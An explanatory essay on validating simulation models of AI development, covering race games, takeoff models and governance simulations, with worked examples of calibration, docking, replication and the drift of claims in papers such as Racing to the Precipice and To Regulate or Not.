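# How far simulation models of AI development can be trusted

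## What these models are and what it means to validate one

A simulation model of AI development is a set of equations or a computer program that represents the organisations building artificial intelligence, or the technology itself, and computes what follows from stated assumptions about them. Researchers build such models because nobody can find out by experiment whether competition makes companies careless, how fast capabilities would rise if AI did the research, or whether a fine would help. People cite the results in arguments for and against regulation, so it matters how reliable they are. Economists, ecologists and epidemiologists have worried about the reliability of their own simulations for decades, and most of the tests worth applying to models of AI development come from those fields.

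### Three families of model

A race game is a game-theoretic model in which developers weigh safety against speed as they compete to be first to build a powerful AI. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a race game, caution slows a developer down, the winner takes a prize, and a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Researchers use these models to study the direction of an effect, such as whether an extra competitor, or better knowledge of a rival's progress, makes developers more or less careful. The results depend heavily on decisiveness, which is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. Developers gain more by cutting corners on safety when a small lead decides the winner than when luck mostly does.

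A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to AI research. It usually consists of equations that link research effort, computing power and progress, with no rival players. It is typically used to estimate how many months or years separate one milestone from the next. The answer tends to depend most on the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the simplest model in which AI does all the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

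Simulations of governance measures compare what happens in an artificial world with and without a rule, such as a licence, an inspection regime, a fine or a treaty. The simulated actors often include regulators and users as well as developers. These simulations are used to test whether a measure makes developers more cautious and whether a cheaper one would work as well. Some are race games with a regulator added, so the two families of models overlap.

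### From assumptions to a result

Modellers get from assumptions to results in three main ways, and a small example shows how they differ. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be Safe or Unsafe. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B is Safe | B is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium model assumes that each developer knows the table and picks its best reply to the other. The modeller then looks for a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. If B is Safe, A earns 5 by being Unsafe and 3 by being Safe; if B is Unsafe, A earns 1 by being Unsafe and 0 by being Safe. A does better by being Unsafe in both cases, and so does B, so both choose Unsafe and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 by being Safe. This result takes two lines of algebra and no computer, but it depends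 on a strong assumption about behaviour. Sornette (2014) argues in *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014) Puzzles, Ising and Agent-Based models* that the equilibrium models central banks use exclude bubbles and crashes by construction, so their users did not expect the crisis of 2008.

In an evolutionary model, a population of developers meet in pairs and sometimes copy one another's strategies, instead of calculating which strategy is best. If a share x of them is Safe, a safe developer earns 3x on average and an unsafe one earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The unsafe developer always earns 1 + x more, so Unsafe spreads. How reliably it spreads depends on the intensity of selection, β, which sets how strongly differences in payoff affect copying. In a common version, a developer copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's lead in payoff. With half the population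 Safe, d is 1.5. At β = 1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one has an 82 per cent chance of copying it. At β = 0.1 the chance is only 54 per cent, and in a small population luck alone can leave everyone Safe.

An agent-based model gives individual actors rules of behaviour and computes what results from their interaction. According to Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, the modeller usually builds from the individual upwards, gives the actors limited knowledge and foresight, and lets them affect each other directly. Suppose A and B play the game every year, both start Safe, and each then repeats whatever it last saw the other do. They stay Safe for ever if neither makes a mistake. If each misreads the other one time in a hundred, then over a long enough run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four cells,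 so half of all moves are Unsafe. The same is true if the error rate is one in a thousand. But at the one-in-a-hundred rate, about five in six simulations that ran for only ten years would show only Safe moves.

If developers instead copy whoever earned more last year, and carry on as before after a tie, with the same one-in-a-hundred chance of a slip, more than 98 per cent of moves are Unsafe in the long run. The payoffs are unchanged; only the modeller's assumption about how developers decide is different.

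That supposition can matter a great deal for policy. If a regulator fines Unsafe conduct by 3, calculating developers switch to Safe at once, because Unsafe now earns 2 against a safe rival, where Safe earns 3, and −2 against an unsafe one, where Safe earns 0. Developers that copy the higher earner don't respond to this fine. In a year when one is Safe and the other Unsafe, the unsafe one still earns 2 and the safe one 0, so both are Unsafe the next year. Only a fine above 5 makes them copy the safe developer instead. One modeller would therefore tell a legislator to set the fine just over 2, and the other just over 5.

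### The vocabulary of testing

Eight terms describe most of the ways modellers check whether to believe a result like that. The examples use the two developers where possible.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that the program or the algebra does what the written description says | Two developers that start Safe and repeat each other's last move without error can never turn Unsafe, so a run in which they do has a bug. |
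| Validation | Checking that a model represents its real target well enough for a stated purpose | Before using the model to set a fine, a modeller looks for evidence that real companies copy the higher earner. |
| Calibration | Choosing parameter values so that a model's output matches data | A modeller tries one error rate after another until the simulated share of Unsafe years equals the share of rushed product releases in some industry. |
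| Stylised fact | A broad empirical regularity that a model is asked to reproduce | Unemployment tends to be low when job vacancies are plentiful, a pattern economists call the Beveridge curve. |
| Overfitting | Matching known data by means of flexibility that does not carry over to new data | With a separate error rate for each developer in each year, the simulation can reproduce any past record and forecast nothing. |
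| Identifiability | Whether the data can tell one set of parameter values, or one mechanism, from another | A record of both developers being Unsafe every year fits calculation and copying equally well. |
| Docking | Aligning two independently built models of one phenomenon to see whether they give the same results, and if not, why | Two teams program the copying game separately, get different shares of Unsafe, and find that one team had resolved ties in favour of Safe. |
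| Out-of-sample test | A comparison of a model's output with data that played no part in building or fitting it | A modeller fits the error rate to releases up to 2022 and then compares the output with releases from 2023 onwards. |

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Platt (2019) points out in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* that some authors reserve "estimation" for work that also tries to recover the true parameter values and their uncertainty, while others use it as a synonym for calibration. The more important distinction is between verification and validation, because a program can run exactly as intended and still represent nothing real. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which simulates ways of planning an economy, insists on this distinction and states that its model has not been externally validated, a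 disclosure more papers should include.

*Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes input validation from output validation. Input validation concerns the behavioural rules, starting conditions and parameters that go into a model, while output validation concerns how closely the results resemble the historical record.

### Why agent-based modellers needed these tests

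An equilibrium model is usually simple enough that a reader can check the algebra. An agent-based model may have dozens of parameters and a rule for every kind of actor, and by 2007 this freedom had hurt the approach's reputation. Windrum and colleagues reported that mainstream economists saw the whole approach as lacking robustness, and themselves accepted much of the criticism. Modellers had produced a wide variety of models, seldom compared them with each other, and had no agreed way of analysing them. In the early models of technological change, validation often meant comparing a handful of runs with a few very general stylised facts.

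A model with enough free parameters can easily pass that test. Windrum and colleagues warn that a model with too many dimensions can produce any result, and that even when it produces the right one, it is hard to trace which assumption was responsible. Their best example is a well-known simulation of competing firms, published by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in 1982, that reproduced the broad historical paths of output, capital, labour and wages. Conventional growth models reproduce those paths too, with none of the simulation's mechanisms, so the match was no reason to prefer Nelson and Winter's account of how firms behave.

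The most common remedy is called indirect calibration, and it has four steps. First, the modeller picks the stylised facts to explain, such as the Beveridge curve. Second, they build a model whose individual rules stay as close as possible to what is known about real firms and workers. Third, they run the model many times at each of many parameter settings and discard every setting under which the curve fails to appear. Fourth, they study the remaining settings to see what produces the curve and whether those settings imply another regularity that could be checked against data. The third step is the weak point, because if the chosen facts are very general, almost no settings are discarded and the model has barely been tested.

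Other modellers tried to tie their work to richer evidence. Werker and Brenner proposed starting from measured ranges for the parameters, then discarding the settings that disagree with observed outcomes. The "history-friendly" school fitted models to the detailed history of a single industry. Windrum and colleagues found that the school's model of the computer industry in practice tracked one company, IBM. Their deeper objection was that many combinations of parameters can generate the same history, so reproducing that history does not show which combination is right.

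Ten years later Fagiolo and colleagues reported real progress, though from a low base. They grade models on four levels. A level 0 model is a caricature, a level 1 model agrees qualitatively with large-scale patterns, a level 2 model agrees with them quantitatively, and a level 3 model also agrees quantitatively with data on individual actors. To be published in economics and finance, a model had to reach level 1. The same survey describes an experiment by Francesco Lamperti that shows how little a loose comparison can establish. He used each of nine simple statistical models in turn to generate data, and tested how often several measures of fit identified the model that had produced the data. Comparing averages identified the right model 44 per cent of the time, comparing variances 22 per cent, and mean squared error, the usual measure, 55 per cent. Lamperti's own measure, which compares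 the patterns of ups and downs over time, identified it 88 per cent of the time. The true model was always among the candidates, which a modeller of the real economy cannot assume.

Modellers were slow to adopt better calibration methods. Platt found in 2019 that in the vast majority of studies they still adjusted parameters by hand until the stylised facts appeared. He compared the calibration methods and found that Bayesian ones, which return a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best guess, consistently did better. But he judged that no method could yet determine the parameters of a large model. Another bad habit is to validate a model on the same data used to calibrate it. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016) reviewed 43 models of how new products and practices spread, all built with real data, and found repeated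 cases of this.

Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, credit agent-based modeling with substantial achievements in explaining why turbulent days in financial markets cluster together and how risk builds up across a financial system. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, describe newer models that start from records of real households and firms and follow actual economic series through time. But *Towards Standardizing Validation Practices in Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) states that the literature still lacks a cohesive framework for validation. It covers 17 validation approaches, according to Vandin (2025) in *Replicated Computations Results (RCR) Report*. Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues (2025), in *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?*, examined 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 and found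 that roughly three quarters included some form of evaluation, but only 12 described a comprehensive validation framework.

### Why a good fit never proves a model true

Even perfect validation practice would leave a logical gap. Rykiel (1996), in a review for ecologists, found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) gave the best-known statement of the second view in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They had in mind the models of groundwater and rock chemistry that American agencies were using to judge whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste.

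Their central point is that inferring a model's truth from its success commits a fallacy, affirming the consequent. If developers copy the higher earner, both will end up Unsafe; both did end up Unsafe; it does not follow that they copy, because calculating developers would have done the same. Several different models can always fit one set of observations, and two mistakes inside a single model can cancel out, so that a faulty model looks correct. (Oreskes and colleagues use "verification" for a demonstration of truth, a much larger thing than checking a program.)

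Taken strictly, this argument is too broad because it applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that a large and varied set of successes makes a serious flaw less probable. Their practical observations are a stronger reason to doubt models. Hydrologists often split their data in two, tuned a model on the first part and tested it on the second. The model usually did badly on the test, so the modellers adjusted the parameters again, which turned the test into more tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the outcome "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five cases in which somebody compared a groundwater model's forecast with events years later. None of the five forecasts was accurate. Such failures typically occurred because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed in a way they did not foresee.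 Several models also relied on records too short to show the range of what could happen.

The usual reply is to ask only whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose, which is how the table above defines validation. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that somebody has to decide what counts as good enough, and that person may want the model to pass. Windrum and colleagues report an anonymous referee's suggestion for a standard that is harder to manipulate. Under this standard, validation succeeds if every model that remains consistent with the observations gives the same answer to the policy question. Suppose the record shows two developers being Unsafe year after year, and calculation and copying are the only explanations that fit. The two models disagree about whether a fine of 3 would work, so the evidence does not support an answer. They agree that a fine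 of 6 would work, because calculating developers change course immediately and copying ones do so after the first slip shows that the safe developer earned more. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a fine of 6 would work, even though nobody has found out which model is true.

### What is harder about AI

Validation is harder for models of AI development. Economists observe only one history, which Windrum and colleagues call "one, unique roll of the dice", and cannot know whether it was typical of what might have happened. Economists usually get around this by pooling many firms or countries and assuming that the same process drives each. But only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and they watch one another closely, so pooling them gives a small sample of cases that are far from independent.

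Data are also scarce on the quantities that a race game depends on. Outsiders can estimate computing power and look up benchmark scores, but they mostly cannot see how a company divides its staff between safety and speed, or what its managers believe about a rival's progress. Windrum and colleagues note that modellers are tempted to calibrate to whatever has already been measured, which here means neglecting behaviour.

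No developer has yet won the kind of race these games describe, and nobody has yet seen AI carry out all of AI research without human help, so a model's output cannot be compared with real results for the outcomes that matter most. An epidemiologist who forecasts next month's cases, by contrast, can check the forecast a month later. Records from earlier years can test parts of a model, but they cannot show that the same relationships will hold once conditions change, which is where the groundwater forecasts failed.

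Input validation is less affected by these problems. Fagiolo and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which economists test whether people follow the rules that small models assume. Researchers can test the assumptions of a race game in the same way, without waiting for a race to finish or for a company to share its files.

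## Identifying what a model is used to claim

How much testing a model needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The first task is therefore to write down the exact sentence the model has to support, including any hedges, and decide what kind of claim it is. An abstract about the two developers and the fine, for example, could easily contain two kinds of claim. "Calculating developers in this game switch to Safe under a fine of 3" is a claim about a table of payoffs, and anyone can check it by hand. "A fine would make AI companies more careful" is a claim about real firms, so checking it takes evidence about them.

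The subject and verb of a sentence help identify what a model is being used to claim. Modellers use words like "developer" and "race" for both things in the program and things in the world, so the same sentence can be about either. The verb shows whether the author thinks something could happen, did happen, will happen or should happen.

### Seven purposes

Researchers in social simulation have distinguished seven purposes for a model: prediction, explanation, description, theoretical exposition, illustration, analogy and social learning. A model that serves one purpose well may be useless for another, so anyone who uses an existing model for a new purpose has to justify it again for that purpose.

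Prediction means reliably anticipating, with useful accuracy, data that the modeller does not yet have. A prediction can be a number, the direction of a trend, or a claim that something will not happen. A predictive model needs repeated successes on data that nobody had when the forecast was made, and a statement of the conditions under which it works. It doesn't need a correct mechanism. The laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas gave good predictions long before anyone could explain them by the motion of molecules. The usual mistake is to tune a model to its own test data, as the hydrologists did. Many papers also say that a model "predicts" whatever the program outputs, so the word alone doesn't show that a paper is claiming prediction in this sense.

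An explanation traces a possible causal chain from plausible mechanisms to an outcome already observed. For example, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and a colleague simulated the network of temples through which Balinese farmers share irrigation water. Their simulation helped explain why the system worked so well, but it gave no reason to expect similar temples elsewhere. An explanation needs evidence that its mechanisms exist, and it must match specified features of the data, preferably several at once. It fails if the match disappears when a minor setting changes, or if a rival mechanism matches just as well, as conventional growth models did in Nelson and Winter's case.

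A description records selected features of one case, such as how staff at a British water company deal with a crisis at a pumping station. Each element needs a documented source. The typical mistake is to generalise from that case to others.

Most race games are theoretical expositions. The modeller works out what follows from a set of assumptions over a wide range of settings, and whether the result is true does not depend on what real companies do. Verification matters most here, because a bug means the modeller has studied different assumptions from those in the paper. The modeller also has to search for exceptions, since a result may hold in only a small part of the possible settings.

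An illustration makes an idea clear through one example, so a single run is enough, provided that nobody mistakes it for a typical one. An analogy is looser. Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which a strategy called tit for tat did well. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. He used the result to think about the informal truces between trenches in the First World War, without fitting the game to any measurements from the trenches. An analogy can suggest good questions, but treating the resemblance as evidence is a mistake.

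Social learning differs from the other purposes because the benefit comes from building the model together. In northern Thailand, cattle herders and forest officials who were in conflict over land helped researchers develop a simulation of it, and gained enough trust to plan a joint experiment on pastures. Success means that the participants understand one another better. Powerful participants may dominate the process, and people who enjoyed building a model may trust its numbers more than they should.

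### What an unfitted model can teach

Data on AI developers are so scarce that people who build race games mostly choose the parameters themselves. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) defends simple models that nobody has fitted to data. Epstein points out that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is already running an implicit model, with assumptions that nobody can inspect. Writing the model down lets other people change the assumptions and see which of them matter. He lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including guiding data collection, putting bounds on plausible outcomes and revealing trade-offs. Plate tectonics, he notes, explains earthquakes, but nobody can use it to predict when the next one will strike. Theory sometimes has to come before data, as when physicists went looking for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they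 existed.

The returns to software research, r, illustrate that last point. Anyone who has worked through the simplest takeoff model knows that r is the quantity to measure. But Epstein's argument shows only that an explicit model is easier to criticise than a hunch. The model may be no more accurate, and it may impress people who would have ignored the hunch.

The economist Robert Sugden addresses the harder problem of how an unrealistic model could justify any belief about the real world. One of the two cases he examines in *Credible Worlds* (2000) is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In the model, owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and the value to owners is spread evenly from zero upwards. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at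 less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

People do buy used cars, so the model is false if taken literally. Akerlof proved only that hidden information stops trade in one imaginary market, with everything else held at values he picked. Sugden argues that applying this result to real markets takes an inductive leap. Varying the assumptions helps, but it only gives confidence that other models would behave the same way. He thinks the leap is safer when the model describes a world that could be real, much as a good novelist invents people who could exist. For that, the assumptions have to fit together and agree with what people know about causes in the real world.

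Sugden describes three ways to infer something about the world from a model, and all three appear in arguments about AI. Suppose that developers in a race game cut corners because a small lead decides the winner. Someone who knows that a small lead also decides real races, and who sees real developers cutting corners, has some reason to think the first causes the second. Someone who knows only that a small lead decides real races has some reason to expect developers to cut corners. Someone who sees only the corner-cutting has some reason to suspect that a small lead decides the race, though managers who underrate the danger would behave the same way. Each inference needs at least one fact about real developers, which further work on the game cannot supply.

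Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, Sugden's other case, supports a more modest claim. Schelling told his readers to scatter two kinds of coin over a grid of 64 squares, leaving some empty, and to move any coin that was unhappy with its neighbours. Even if a coin is content when only a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, the board sorts itself into sharply separate areas. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation: an account of how something could come about, with no claim that it did come about that way. It refutes the belief that only strong prejudice or deliberate policy can segregate a city. It leaves open what segregated Chicago. (Sugden thinks that Schelling meant to claim more than a possibility, because he spends so many pages on real cases.)

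A how-possibly explanation is most useful when someone had thought the outcome impossible. The payoff table for the two developers meets that condition, at least for anyone who believes that companies will always create a safe industry if they all prefer one.

In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, Sugden (2023) limits his earlier defence of unrealistic models. He still approves of purely conceptual work, such as testing whether a definition of rationality is coherent. But he sees little or no scientific value in starting from a known regularity and then looking for any assumptions, however unrealistic, that reproduce it within the standard theory. Such models are not what he meant by credible worlds. By the same standard, an author who adjusts the payoffs of a race game until the developers neglect safety has not explained why real developers neglect it.

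### From "could" to "will" and "should"

One objection to models of this kind is that they support only the claim that something could happen, while the people who cite them want to claim that it will happen or to recommend what to do. I think this is true of most race games.

The opposite outcome is usually possible too. A fine of 3 makes calculating developers careful but leaves copying developers careless, and neither rule is absurd. A model that includes only one of these rules can provide a sound how-possibly explanation, but it doesn't justify a forecast. A recommendation requires two forecasts, one with the measure and one without it, and a judgement about which outcome is better.

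Governments do act on mere possibilities, and a bad enough one may justify inspections or a contingency plan before anyone can estimate its probability. The justification then depends on the severity of the harm and on someone's judgement that the danger is not remote, neither of which comes from the simulation.

### How one race model's claims drifted

Claims often grow stronger as research is passed on. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary race game in which developers either follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. The paper explains that sufficient data did not yet exist, and offers a "baseline model" for understanding "what outcomes are possible under certain conditions". This use of the model is theoretical exposition, and the paper tests it appropriately by varying the number of competitors and how a disaster's losses fall on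 them. Yet the conclusion calls the model "directly useful for policy makers", which those tests could not establish.

*To Regulate or Not*, the version published in a journal in 2020, is more cautious. Its subtitle replaces "the race for AI supremacy" with "an Idealised AI Race". According to the abstract, the approach is theoretical because there is "no easy access to data describing this alleged AI race", and the aim is to understand the race's "potential dynamics". These are still claims about what could follow from assumptions. But the abstract also mentions conditions that "require the promotion of risk-taking", which is a recommendation.

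In an article for the general public in The Conversation, members of the team accurately call the simulated races "hypothetical", but they also write that they adjusted the variables to "predict how real-world AI races might pan out". Even with the "might", this is a claim to prediction. To support it, they would need something like a list of real technology races, sorted by length before anyone knew how careful the winners would be.

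They report next that in short races the competitors programmed to ignore safety "always won". This is a claim about the simulation, so rerunning the program can settle it. The claim also omits a condition, since in the 2019 version these competitors die out even in short races if a setback is likely enough.

The last claim is the advice that the races due to finish soonest will be "the most important to regulate". Even in the model, regulating short races raises welfare only at intermediate risk, which in the 2019 example means a chance of a setback between 33 and 78 per cent. The article omits this condition. Han and colleagues also measure length in development rounds, with 100 in their short example and a million in their long one, so a regulator would first have to decide how many rounds a real project contains.

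### When the output is a date

Readers can make a different mistake with takeoff models, which is to treat a calendar date as a forecast even when the author didn't intend one. Suppose AI does all AI research from January 2028, the stock of hardware stays fixed, and software efficiency takes six months to double for the first time. In the simplest model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, that factor is 0.89, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take just over three years. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.19, and the same gain takes just over twelve years.

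An author could report this in several ways. "Progress accelerates if r is above 1" is theoretical exposition, and algebra is enough to check it. "With r at 1.2 and a start in January 2028, the thousandfold gain arrives in early 2031" is only a calculation, even though it gives a precise date. "Software will be a thousand times more efficient by early 2031" is a prediction. It needs evidence for the starting date, the first doubling time and r (an r of 0.8 would have moved the date to 2040), as well as a record of earlier forecasts that came true.

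*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book written for the Club of Rome, shows how easily readers mistake one kind of claim for another. It contained simulated curves of world population, resources and pollution far into the future. The book warned that the curves were not exact predictions for particular years, but critics attacked them as failed forecasts anyway. The book was partly to blame, because it also said the model was good enough to be of some use to decision-makers but never made clear what that use was. An author who publishes dates should state in advance what they are for. Otherwise the author can claim credit for dates that prove right and excuse wrong ones as illustrations.

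| Type of claim | Example | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Software will be a thousand times more efficient by 2031. | Repeated success on data that nobody had at the time of the forecast |
| Explanation | Competition led these companies to shorten their safety testing. | Evidence that the mechanism operates, a match to several observed patterns, and a comparison with rival mechanisms |
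| Description | This is how one company decided to release one system. | A documented source for each element |
| Theoretical exposition | In this game, an extra competitor makes developers less careful. | Verification, and a wide search for settings in which the result fails |
| Illustration | Developers who all prefer a safe industry could still create an unsafe one. | One correct run from credible assumptions |
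| Analogy | An AI race is like an arms race. | Whether it suggests questions that somebody can then test by other means |
| Social learning | The officials and developers who built this model now understand each other better. | Evidence from the participants |
| Recommendation | Regulate the shortest races first. | Well-supported predictions with and without the measure, and a defence of the way the author ranks the outcomes |

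## Rebuilding a model and comparing it with a rival

Most race games are theoretical expositions, so the first thing to check is whether their results follow from their assumptions. The best way is replication, in which somebody else rebuilds the model from its published description and sees whether the new version gives the published results. This works for algebra as well as for programs. Modellers can also dock two rival models, which means aligning their assumptions one at a time until the results agree or it is clear which assumption makes them differ.

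### How modellers rebuild and dock

Someone replicating a simulation normally writes a new program from the published description alone, because copying the original code would copy its bugs too. They note every detail the description leaves out, such as what happens in a tie. They then run the new program at the published settings, compare the results by a standard they fixed in advance, and trace each discrepancy to its cause. Finally, they vary the modeling choices that had little justification to see whether the main result holds. Reading the original code is also useful, and outsiders have found errors in a takeoff model that way, but it doesn't show whether the published description is complete.

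Rebuilding a model from its published description is getting easier. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave AI agents the original data and a description of the methods for 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents never saw the papers, the code or the results. They recovered most of the published findings, though some agents did much better than others, and some of the failures came from gaps in the papers themselves. The papers analysed data rather than running simulations, but descriptions of simulations have similar gaps.

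The term "docking" comes from spacecraft. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) knew of only one earlier comparison like the one in *Aligning Simulation Models*. Robert Axelrod had built a small model of how culture spreads. Each square of a grid holds a village with, for example, five customs, and each custom can take one of fifteen forms. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one custom at random. If both villages have the same form of that custom, the first village adopts its neighbour's form of another custom. Villages with more in common therefore influence each other more often. A run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common.

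The other model, Sugarscape, had about 20,000 lines of code, compared with 1,500 in Axelrod's. Its inhabitants roam a landscape in search of sugar, and they can trade, fight, reproduce and fall ill. To align the two models, Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein switched off movement, put one inhabitant on every square, gave the landscape edges and replaced Sugarscape's rule for culture with Axelrod's. The researchers then ran both models in twelve settings and compared how many distinct cultural regions were left at the end of a run.

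In eleven of the twelve, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two programs. The exception was a 20 by 20 grid, on which Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The researchers attributed this to a difference they had noticed at the start but thought too small to fix. Axelrod's program picked a village at random at every step, so some villages acted twice before others had acted once. Sugarscape worked through the whole list in random order before starting again. Once Axtell changed this, the results for the large grid agreed too.

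Axtell and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement. Numerical identity means that both models give exactly the same numbers, which is hard to achieve when programs use chance. Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests find no difference between the two models' distributions of results. Relational equivalence means only that the results follow the same pattern, such as rising or falling together. The two programs already agreed at this last level before the fix. In both, the larger grid ended up with fewer regions than a grid of 10 by 10, which was the result Axelrod cared about most. Relational equivalence is often enough for a policy argument, because the argument depends on whether a measure raises or lowers the danger.

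The usual statistical test is flawed for this purpose because two models pass whenever it fails to detect a difference between them. A test on only a few runs detects very little, so a careless comparison is more likely to succeed. Axtell and colleagues would prefer modellers to state how large a difference they could accept and then show that the actual difference is smaller.

The exercise took about 60 hours, including a meeting to clear up ambiguities in Axelrod's text. The researchers could then change one assumption and keep the rest fixed. When they let the inhabitants move again, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. The lasting diversity in Axelrod's model depended on its inhabitants staying in place, which would have been easy to miss by studying that model alone.

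### A result that depended on when the program stopped

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt another of Axelrod's models, a 1986 simulation of how groups enforce norms. Twenty agents repeatedly get the chance to cheat. A cheater gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Any agent who sees the cheating can take 9 points from the cheater but loses 2 by doing so. The more successful agents leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Because punishers lose points, agents tend to stop punishing and cheating spreads. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punish anyone who fails to punish a cheater. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and every run ended with the norm against cheating firmly in place.

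Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's metanorms model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had reported, but later it usually collapsed. When cheating is rare, forgiving agents are rarely punished for their leniency, so forgiveness can spread by chance until cheating is advantageous again. The norm collapsed sooner when Galan and Izquierdo cut the mutation rate to a tenth, divided the metanorm's costs and penalties by ten, or used other reasonable rules for choosing which agents reproduce. But it survived in almost all runs when they raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, because cheating was then frequent enough that forgiving agents kept being punished, which stopped forgiveness from spreading.

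Axelrod's numbers replicated, but his conclusion that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough did not. In the long run, the starting conditions of this model make no difference. Galan and Izquierdo excuse this because nobody in 1986 had the computing power to run a million generations. They also concede that it is unclear how much real time a generation represents, so a million may be no more realistic than a hundred. A modeller who can't say how long a run should last ought at least to report whether the answer changes with its length. The same applies to the evolutionary race game, which also depends on a rule for copying success.

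### Armstrong's race, worked through

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known race game, is simple enough to replicate with a pocket calculator. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

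Safety can change a score by at most 1, so ability mostly decides the race when μ is large, and corner-cutting does when μ is small. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But lowering safety also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

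If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k is e(n − 1) + 1. More capable teams therefore choose more safety, and the danger comes from winners with low capability. If capabilities are public, the result depends only on the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The leader sets its safety at that gap divided by e, again up to 1, which is the highest level that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to undercut it. The risk of disaster is then calculated by averaging over all the capabilities the teams could randomly receive.

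| What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is below k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to that |

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. With no information, μ equals en and the risk is 0. With private information, k is 2, so the risk is 4/(3 × 4), or 0.333. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 0.417. Here the risk rises as the teams know more, which is the result that made the paper well known. Now let e and μ both be 0.5.

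| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.667 |

Having no information is still safest, but public information is now safer than private. With private information, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 0.5/1.5, or one third. With public information, a leader that knows it is far ahead can choose a much higher level. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this exception in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they write simply that danger increases with what teams know.

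### The same race with luck added

In Armstrong's model, even the slightest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that set-up for a race between two states but let luck play a part. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50. Armstrong's model corresponds to infinite m. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game about whether two countries would agree to a moratorium, uses the same curve but with an uncertainty parameter σ, equal to 1/m. Anyone docking models must first convert parameters like these to a common form.

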